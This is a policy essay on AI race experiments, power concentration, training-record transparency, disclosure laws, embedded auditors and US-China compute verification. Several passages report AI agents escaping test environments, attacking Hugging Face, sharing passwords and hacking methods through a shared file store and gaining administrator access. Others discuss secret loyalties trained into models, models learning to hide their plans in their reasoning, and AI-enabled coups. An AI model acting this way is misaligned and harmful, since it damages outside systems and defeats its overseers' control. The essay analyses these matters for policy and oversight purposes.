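Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a simple development race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a large prize, but might then lose everything. The chance of this loss rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

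The researchers had planned to test whether people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% instead of 60%, and found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns. In their fullest analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

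The first pattern suggests that seeing a rival's choices can spread recklessness as well as restraint. But players could always see each other's past moves and progress, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been safer without that information. Also, only a winner could suffer a loss, and it never harmed the opponent. Players therefore had no shared catastrophe to avoid, whereas avoiding one is the main reason firms cooperate in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

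Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. Choices also varied much more from person to person than they did from game to game for most of the models.

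A model can choose a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices are therefore weak evidence of strategy, and the other seven models would need similar checks before anyone could treat their choices as considered decisions.

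The researchers also ran small trials with three to five players. Adding players had no consistent effect on how often models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), much as people seemed to. When told to adopt a risk-taking personality, it did the opposite, choosing Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

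## Whether spreading AI spreads power

Companies that advanced together without racing could still end up ruling everyone else, and Kokotajlo accepts this about Plan A. He told 80,000 Hours that having many companies in many countries wouldn't be enough by itself, because "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" could form an oligarchy. He expects that if AI systems eventually run almost the whole economy and the armed forces, whoever controls the AI will control everything.

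He would therefore combine many developers with total research transparency, so that people who don't control powerful AI could at least see what its owners were doing with it. He claims only that this would leave power less concentrated than the other plans his group has described would, not less concentrated than it is today.

### What people gain from a choice of AI

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that letting anyone pay to use ChatGPT or Claude gives users little real power. The AI may refuse a request or quietly do it badly. Its developer may have trained it to serve somebody else's interests, as the plan says xAI and Google appear to have done in cases blatant enough for people to notice. A government could secretly order a developer to do the same. In a constitutional crisis, the developer or the government could drop any rules it had published for the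 AI.

Competition would help with some of this. If several companies had equally good AI, each would have a reason to offer customers firmer control over it. People whose government used AI for propaganda might be able to get honest answers from a foreign AI. But a government willing to do that would probably also try to block foreign services.

Customers would also have less leverage in other ways. In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, so a general strike would achieve little. Most people would live partly on a "citizens' dividend", which the government would fund by limiting the growth of compute and robots and charging for permission to build more. Kokotajlo counts the dividend as a way to spread economic power. It would do so while the government kept paying, but it would also make people depend on the government they might need to oppose.

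### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. They could replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI, train secret loyalties into systems that the government later adopts, or keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack into military systems or design weapons.

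Rival developers would be most useful against a group with exclusive access to an advanced model. If a chief executive used an unreleased model to attack military networks, defenders could use another company's model to find and repair the same weaknesses. They would need that company's best model, though, which might also be unreleased.

Competing AI companies would also make a secret loyalty less useful. Suppose an army bought equal numbers of drones from four AI companies, and one company's executive had secretly made its drones loyal to himself. He would control a quarter of the drones, which might still be enough if he could keep the other forces from intervening. To stop him, the officers in charge of the remaining drones would have to recognise the coup in time and be willing to resist it. The four systems also might not be fully independent. If one developer trained a new model on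 another's outputs, the new model might copy a hidden loyalty along with the skills.

Having several developers does least to stop a head of state who openly demands obedient AI, and it may even help him. The competition that helps customers leave a bad developer also helps a government replace one that refuses its demands on principle. When Anthropic refused to relax the limits in its Pentagon contract in February 2026, the US government could stop using its products because other companies sold similar ones. A sole supplier would have been harder to replace, although the government might have tried to take it over.

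### What public training records could reveal

The transparency plan says that total research transparency "basically kills" the threat of secret loyalties. If a developer misled people about a model's goals, outsiders could search the public training logs for the origin of those goals. According to the plan, this should work against governments too, unless the United States and China agreed to keep the same secrets.

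Kokotajlo gives the example of a researcher who finds that Claude is biased in favour of Anthropic. At present, outsiders can measure such a bias but can't see where it came from. With public training records, they could judge whether Anthropic added it deliberately or it emerged by accident, though he expects many cases to remain unclear. Cotra makes a similar argument about AI systems that governments and militaries may come to depend on.

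Public training records could also help courts and legislatures check the regulators. Suppose a regulator blocks a company's model as unsafe, and the company says the government is punishing it for its politics. If the training is secret, a judge has to choose between the accounts of two interested parties. Public records would let independent experts compare the blocked model with ones the regulator approved.

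Government auditors alone might miss or ignore such abuses. In the plan's example, American companies all train the same political bias into their models, and the American auditors either are too busy to notice it or share it. Chinese auditors might notice but not care. Members of the other American party would have a strong reason to look for the bias and publicise it, but they would need access to the records.

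The claim that transparency would eliminate the threat still goes too far. Someone who wanted to hide a loyalty would try to put it in the training data that stays in Plan A's closed database, perhaps as a few examples that teach the model to respond differently to one person. AI systems could search the database, but people would then have to trust those systems. Hiding a loyalty would still be possible, though much harder than it is now, because the plotter would have to get it past both the monitors and the searches.

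Training records also can't show what someone will order an AI to do later. A military model that follows every order from its commander could take part in a coup even without a secret loyalty. People could learn from the records that the model was this obedient, but somebody would still have to stop the army from using it.

### What a food label can't do

Kokotajlo compares training records to the ingredient lists on food packaging. Without a list, shoppers have to take the manufacturer's word that a product is healthy. A list helps them check that claim, though they can still make mistakes.

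A food label is useful because shoppers can buy something else and inspectors can punish a company that lies. Someone who learned that the police were using AI built to obey the president personally couldn't choose a different police force. They would need a court whose rulings the government obeyed, a legislature that could withhold money, or an election that the president could lose. Public records would give those institutions better evidence but wouldn't protect them from a president who ignored their authority.

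Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that full transparency wouldn't be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, though he considers it one of the most important first steps. He would also give people access to honest AI advisers that were good at forecasting, to make propaganda less effective, and have the United States and China agree not to train AI to be extremely persuasive.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, companies invent reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, which could either protect democracy or help destroy it. Voters press politicians to use them when answering questions about their past conduct and their plans. But Kokotajlo says leaders could easily use them instead to find and remove disloyal officials, while never taking the test themselves. He thinks a ban would be worse, because a government might build them in secret. He would rather have many companies in many countries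 make them, so that voters could insist on a machine their own government hadn't tampered with. Having several suppliers matters a good deal here, but voters also need enough power to make politicians take the test.

### Who could read people's conversations with AI

Plan A would also give governments more ways to monitor their citizens. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project scenario, objects that almost all AI use would be on machines where governments could physically access readable data. If businesses, engineers and political campaigns all relied on AI, officials could in principle monitor nearly everything that mattered. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on everyone's computer.

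The plan allows some use without records, known as zero data retention. The critic gives three worldwide caps, measured in the computing power of Nvidia H100 chips. The shares below assume full use worldwide in every category, and the last column assumes a population of 8 billion.

| Type of use | Cap, in H100 equivalents | Share of total | Chips per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer use with no records** | 100,000 | 0.0001% | 1 for every 80,000 people |
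| **"Probabilistic" zero retention** | 100 million | 0.1% | 1 for every 80 people |
| **Use without zero retention** | 100 billion | 99.9% | About 12 each |

"Probabilistic" presumably means the data centre would keep records of some randomly chosen requests. The smallest cap could still cover a fair amount of ordinary conversation. If one H100 running a small model produced 5,000 tokens a second, 100,000 of them could give everyone in the world about 5,400 tokens a day, or roughly 4,000 words. That would be enough to ask about an illness or a divorce in private, though only with an AI well behind the frontier. A newspaper or an opposition party would need more if its competitors had AI agents working all day.

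The critic also says that nothing in the plan would force governments to respect these privacy rules. If either country broke the limits on AI development, the other could destroy its data centres, but neither would face a comparable penalty for reading its citizens' conversations. New advanced open-weight models would be illegal, so people couldn't avoid monitoring by running one on their own computers.

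Kokotajlo's main reply is that surveillance would be even worse under every alternative to Plan A except a halt, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. A government could drop the privacy rules under any plan. He also says that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of use unlogged.

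That concession makes the objection less damaging to Plan A as a whole, but it also means the plan's limits are stricter than its authors think necessary. Their reason was the risk of misuse. One of them agreed with a commenter that allowing open weights would probably lead to terrorists engineering pandemics eventually, though better defences might prevent the worst outcomes. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes this as a conflict between control and distribution, in which some dangers are a reason to restrict access to models and research, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to widen it.

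Another commenter doubted that Plan A would change much, since the US government can already, in theory, monitor conversations in large data centres. Someone else replied that the government currently has to demand records from a company and give a reason. It can lie about the reason, but with direct access to the hardware it wouldn't have to ask at all. The critic added that open weights protect even people who never use them, much as widespread encryption does. If many people have private AI, using it doesn't look suspicious, and anyone who comes to fear the government can switch to it.

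Competition might provide some privacy under Plan A. If published research made the leading models about equally capable, companies would need to attract customers in other ways, perhaps with a believable promise of privacy. European governments that wanted to use a shared AI for state secrets might insist on inspections to make sure none of the others was listening. The critic wasn't much reassured by a choice between American, Chinese and European regulators, and didn't expect foreigners to get the same protection as European governments.

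Kokotajlo also proposes audits that would reveal only the answer to a specific question. An AI agent would examine the data on a person's device, tell the government, for example, whether the person was a terrorist, and then delete itself. This could replace a lot of bulk data collection, but only if someone other than the government controlled the questions. Otherwise, the government could use the same kind of agent to identify everyone who planned to attend a protest.

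Naam thinks Plan A's whole approach is well-intentioned but authoritarian. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Naam says the proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' freedom of speech and limit government searches. Mowshowitz replies that free countries already impose serious restrictions, including income tax reporting and the Covid lockdowns, without becoming dictatorships. Neither gave officials access to most of what people write, ask and plan, so these examples offer only limited reassurance about Plan A.

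### Whether leaders would leave out the parts that limit them

A commenter on the same critique objected more broadly that any plan to manage AI safely and spread power has a nearly identical alternative that is just as safe but leaves more power with the people who carry it out. The commenter argued that those people would always rationally choose the alternative. China, for instance, would have no reason to prefer Plan A to the same plan without private AI use.

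The argument works well for privacy. If Washington and Beijing both dropped zero data retention, each would gain power over its own citizens without losing anything to the other. The argument also works fairly well for public research. The two governments need to inspect each other's data centres, but they could use auditors and keep the results between themselves. Their deal would still work, but the public would lose its means of checking them.

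Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says in Mowshowitz's survey that some ways to pause AI concentrate power far more than others. Under Plan A, any of perhaps two to five powers could shut down AI computing around the world, including its own. Buterin thinks this is much better than letting a few powers cut off their enemies while exempting themselves. Leaders have less reason to abuse a shutdown that would also wreck their own economies.

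"Always" is also too strong because leaders don't know who will hold power next. A president who expects the other party to win an election may want limits on what the next president can do with AI. Kokotajlo argues that even someone who hopes to become a dictator should worry that a rival will win instead. This gives leaders some reason to accept limits while the outcome is uncertain, but much less once one of them is confident of winning. The parts of Plan A that protect the public would therefore be safest if they took effect before anyone had secured control, and if other countries and companies had come to depend on them.

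The commenter concluded that only a halt could avoid concentrating power. But governments would have to police a halt too, and officials who controlled the inspections could protect a secret project of their own. One of Plan A's authors replied that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that splitting power among several governments, including some real democracies, would be far better than having one global dictator. He agreed that AGI tends to concentrate power and that resisting this will be very hard.

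Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of the scenario, worries that a deal that began with national leaders could easily become a way for them to consolidate power over domestic opponents. He expects AI to cause serious political conflict inside the United States and China well before either has superintelligence. Republicans fear another round of censorship by technology companies, Democrats fear the companies' owners, and China's leaders fear losing control of their population. Ngo thinks any treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of existing regulation in each country.

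Ngo also objects to how the scenario ends. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and they hand them control of the world in 2040. Even if experts were confident that this was safe, Ngo says, most people couldn't understand and consent to it so quickly. International regulators also seem to run the process, but he would want each country's citizens to decide how much influence AI should have. Mowshowitz would also like a slower handover and says the authors would too. After a handover like the one in the scenario, the AI systems' values would matter more than how many companies had built them.

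### More projects that could break the deal

Davidson's criticism in Forethought is a bigger problem for the idea that having many developers makes AI safer. If someone broke the deal, the compute that countries had added during the slowdown would make an intelligence explosion much faster. The AI Futures Project estimates a fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase in compute. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

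One secret project might then gain an overwhelming advantage before anyone else could respond. Each year, more companies and countries would have enough compute and knowledge to attempt such a project. Open research would add to the danger, because companies would have to publish even the algorithms that regulators had forbidden them to use, and a project that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once.

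Suppose each project independently had a 1% chance of trying this each year. The chance that at least one would try within ten years is about 26% with three projects and 87% with 20. These figures are invented, and better monitoring could make attempts less likely. But having 19 equally capable rivals offers little protection if one project can pull far ahead of them all in a day. Kokotajlo's group proposes deterring such attempts by threatening to destroy the offender's data centres, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat.

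Davidson also worries about which countries would gain. Under Plan A, the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%, so no single country would have a majority. But if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race that followed, partly because of its industrial strength. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator, the worst result for anyone concerned about concentrated power.

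An American victory could also end in dictatorship, as Davidson argues in his work on coups. He says his objection is far from decisive, since he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination. He tentatively prefers to begin by freezing the growth of compute and letting software improve slowly. That would leave less hardware for a secret project to exploit and keep the balance between the United States and China closer to today's. It would also leave most of the world's AI computing power in the United States, so other countries would have to rely on American institutions to stop a president or chief executive from misusing it.

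## What the law and outside assessors can see today

American institutions can restrain a president or a chief executive only if the people in them know what AI companies are doing. In late 2026, most of what they know comes from documents the companies write about themselves. Plan A would let anyone search a company's training code and experiments. European and American law instead gives the public summaries and lets fairly few officials see more.

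### What companies must disclose

The European Union has the widest powers. Under its AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay.

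Companies have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, which had $14 billion of annual revenue in February 2026, 3% would be $420 million.

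The Commission can ask for source code when it evaluates a model, so its inspectors could read some of what Plan A would publish, but they would have to keep trade secrets confidential. This is closer to filtered transparency, in which auditors see the research and the public sees only what the auditors release.

The Act is weakest on models that aren't yet on sale, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. This exemption matters because AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Commission has reportedly asked both companies how they contain the models they test. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing because of the exemption. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported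 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers even models that a company uses only internally. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

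The public can't read those summaries, and companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish if they explain why. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not count. Most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

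New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies less time to report an incident and imposes higher penalties for repeated violations.

| Instrument | Who discloses | What, and to whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Training data summary to the public; documents and serious incidents to regulators | Incidents without undue delay; documents on request | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
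| **California's SB 53** | Mainly large frontier developers | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents and internal-use risks to the state | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers | Framework to the public; incidents to the state | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
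| **US pre-release framework** | Developers that volunteer | The model, to federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release | None |
| **White House Accord** | Six companies that signed | Audit findings, to each company's own board | No deadline | None |

A $1 million penalty is about 40 minutes of revenue for a company that earns $14 billion a year. The state laws probably get less of their force from fines than from publicity and the trouble a company could face in other lawsuits if its published framework turned out to be false. Neither law requires a developer to reveal how it trains its models.

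Congress could also override both. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains that the order itself didn't cancel any law. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws in court and to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Justice Department set up a task force for the lawsuits. In April the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI, and the court suspended enforcement, according to *AI International Competition* (2026). That law covers hiring and lending decisions, so the case is weak evidence of whether SB 53 would survive.

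In March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, as Crowell & Moring's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026) reports. Congress hadn't done so by late October. It was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would set rules for internal risk management and outside evaluation, but Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation.

### Washington's early look at new models

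The federal government has relied on a voluntary arrangement. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to set up a framework through which developers could let them examine a model 30 days before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials were to develop a classified test of hacking ability and use it to decide which models the framework should cover. The director of the National Security Agency would have the final say, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

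Officials can learn a lot from a month with a finished model, especially about its hacking abilities. They would find it much harder to detect a secret loyalty that affected the model's behaviour only when a particular person gave it orders. To look for one, they would want the training records, which the framework isn't designed to collect. The public learns even less than officials do, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework worked.

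Cooperation has also become less voluntary in practice. In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable public model by using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in all but name.

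The government can therefore stop a model even though it has little legal right to inspect how the developer trained it. This is awkward for anyone worried about abuse by the government or the developer.

### What six companies promised the president

The six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models, both in training and in use, for dangers such as hacking and chemical or biological threats. According to IANS, each company will have an internal team to check that the monitoring works and an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it independently. A committee of independent directors will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

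The companies don't have to publish what the auditors find, and Gan points out that they face no penalties for breaking the Accord. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

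Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the released documents that would let the group enforce the Accord.

The promises may still acquire some legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed them. If a model caused harm, a court might ask why its developer had no outside auditor when competitors had promised to hire one.

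The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also opened an investigation into several AI companies. Baker Botts expects the agency to force executives to testify and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). A company that advertised its audits and then skipped them would be an obvious target for the agency.

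Some states are going further than the Accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Illinois law requires safety audits, and that California passed laws in October creating a process to validate AI auditors. Validation could at least stop companies from choosing an auditor who knows very little about AI.

### What METR could not ask

An auditor's qualifications matter less if the company decides what the auditor may see. METR had this problem with its Frontier Risk Report. It could send four companies written questions about known concerns such as neuralese, but not open-ended questions about their training.

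On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra repeats a friend's comparison with a security audit of a building. The auditor can't see the blueprints and has to ask the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?", and the owner's honest answer could be wrong.

Vague promises are another problem for a questionnaire. Many AI companies say they don't intend to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide its plans instead of abandoning them. Several companies have reported that they trained on this reasoning by accident. METR could ask a company whether it had kept its promise, but nobody has defined "too much", so two companies could do different things and both say yes. With open training records, researchers could see how much pressure each company had applied and argue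 about whether it was dangerous.

Confidentiality also made it harder for METR's staff to think through what they found. In METR's first exercise with someone working inside a company, only one METR employee was allowed to know what was happening. For three weeks he had to avoid giving anything away in meetings with his own manager. If he found something odd, he couldn't ask a colleague whether it mattered, as a researcher normally would.

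Cotra still thinks third-party auditing is the likelier route, because the companies and the US government would have to give up so much under total transparency. Auditors can study a training method without giving it to the developer's competitors, and American auditors can do so without showing it to China. METR is working to develop such a system, so Cotra has a professional interest in its success, but she says it would be second best because anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust powerful AI.

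### Assessors inside the companies

She was especially hopeful about embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company and can follow up on what they find. Anthropic has since moved towards this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

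Anthropic compares the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal authority over the bank, and the bank can't end the examination because it dislikes the findings. METR has no such authority, but it can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' reports are mostly secret.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for behaviour such as deception, and Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine what happens inside AI systems. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

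Redacting the details of a training method would do little harm if the assessor's conclusion remained, but it could do much more if the method was the reason for that conclusion. For example, if an assessor found that a new training method made a model more likely to deceive people, the company could reasonably call the method confidential, but other developers would need to know about it to avoid the same mistake. Delay could do similar harm, because a warning about a model is most useful before the company uses that model to build the next one.

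An incident at OpenAI shows what embedded staff could add. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found they could leave files in a shared software store and used it to exchange passwords and hacking techniques. Zvi Mowshowitz inferred from OpenAI's account that the company had kept training the same model instead of returning to an earlier version. If so, the model may have retained what it learned from breaking the rules. Clark couldn't tell whether this was true and urged OpenAI to explain what it had done.

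An assessor with access to the training records could probably settle the question quickly. The public would learn the answer if the question was within the assessor's remit and OpenAI didn't redact the answer. Under total research transparency, Clark could have looked it up himself, even though he works for a competitor.

A few people can also check only so much, especially now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code. Six assessors can sample that code and investigate whatever seems suspicious, perhaps with AI to help them search, but they can't replace the many outsiders Plan A relies on.

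### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

Assessors could tell companies whether their competitors were keeping a promise to slow down, but the promise itself might break the law. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly supported his proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI.

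The subscribers hope to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that an agreement to slow progress reduces what customers get for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone. The employees had asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

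The subscribers object to companies slowing down together for safety, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company deciding by itself to slow down. If Gan's model is right about how little one company's restraint achieves, a slowdown by one company is much less useful than the joint slowdown the subscribers want the court to forbid.

To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Several executives praising the same essay in public may not be enough. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also released new flagship models in November, so the subscribers may struggle to show that anyone has slowed down.

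If a court found an agreement, the companies couldn't count on safety as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the Court wouldn't accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies could argue that the danger in their case is far greater, but they would be asking judges for an exception that Congress hasn't made.

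Companies have more room to agree on safety standards. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research ventures and work on standards get a "rule of reason" analysis, which weighs an agreement's benefits and harms instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A shared test for hacking ability would be easier to defend than a shared release date. But Crowell & Moring warns that the regular meetings promised in the Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

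Amodei had anticipated the problem and wrote that the government could help by mediating between companies, or at least by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. Their positions are partly compatible. Companies can share a method for detecting deception without a waiver, but agreeing to postpone their next training runs would be much riskier legally.

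Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help cautious lawyers approve more safety discussions, but neither guidance nor a promise by federal officials not to prosecute would stop private customers from suing. Companies would probably need an act of Congress to protect them from those suits.

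Companies that want to talk about slowing down might not get much sympathy from regulators. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, has warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. His concern is reasonable, since the companies that want these talks would also benefit most if nobody new could catch up.

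Companies could avoid the antitrust problem if a law set the pace for all of them, because they would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. They might also slow down without any deal by watching each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms keep to a safer pace because each can see when the other speeds up and would respond by racing. American courts generally don't treat merely observing and reacting to competitors as an agreement. Regular public reports from embedded assessors could make it easier for companies to watch each other, as long as they didn't first agree privately on how to respond.

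### What a lawsuit can uncover

Courts usually get involved after something has gone wrong, but they can force a company to answer questions, while an assessor can only ask. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state claims that OpenAI broke a law against unfair competition, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

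The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

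OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. This defence has some merit, especially if its competitors have had similar incidents and said less about them. Companies may wrongly conclude that they should look less hard for failures they would then have to report. A rule that opened every company's records would remove the advantage of not looking for failures.

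The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled. If both organisations were found to have misled a million people, the total would be $5 billion.

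California's lawsuit against OpenAI may be more valuable for the evidence it produces than for any money. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta complained that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI hasn't been transparent. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages and test records and question staff under oath. It could find out, for example, who knew that agents were escaping and whether anyone proposed stopping the tests. Pennsylvania and 14 other states have also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

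Much of this evidence might remain secret, since judges often let companies keep trade secrets out of the public record. A settlement could also end the case before a trial made anything public. Lawsuits take years, so OpenAI will have trained several generations of models by the time a judge decides whether it tested these responsibly. If California wins, the judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but could do little to enforce a similar order against a developer in China.

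## What an agreement between governments would have to settle

A slowdown that covered developers in both the United States and China would need an agreement between governments that don't trust each other. Plan A assumes that each side will cheat if it can get away with it. Its deal would therefore let each government find the other's chips, check how they were being used and, if the deal failed, destroy the ones added since it began.

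### Finding the chips

Chips are much easier to find than ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, and Plan A also starts by checking it.

As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Both governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to check compliance. The governments would then trace existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors would use sales records to find many of the others. Finally, both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", that the other side could inspect.

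The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The missing chips could be mostly Chinese, so this estimate doesn't support Alexander's conclusion that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. The project also estimates that China could secretly set aside between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) if it planned well and began a year before the deal. China starts the scenario with about 8% of the world's total, so the top of that range would be more than a sixth of its compute.

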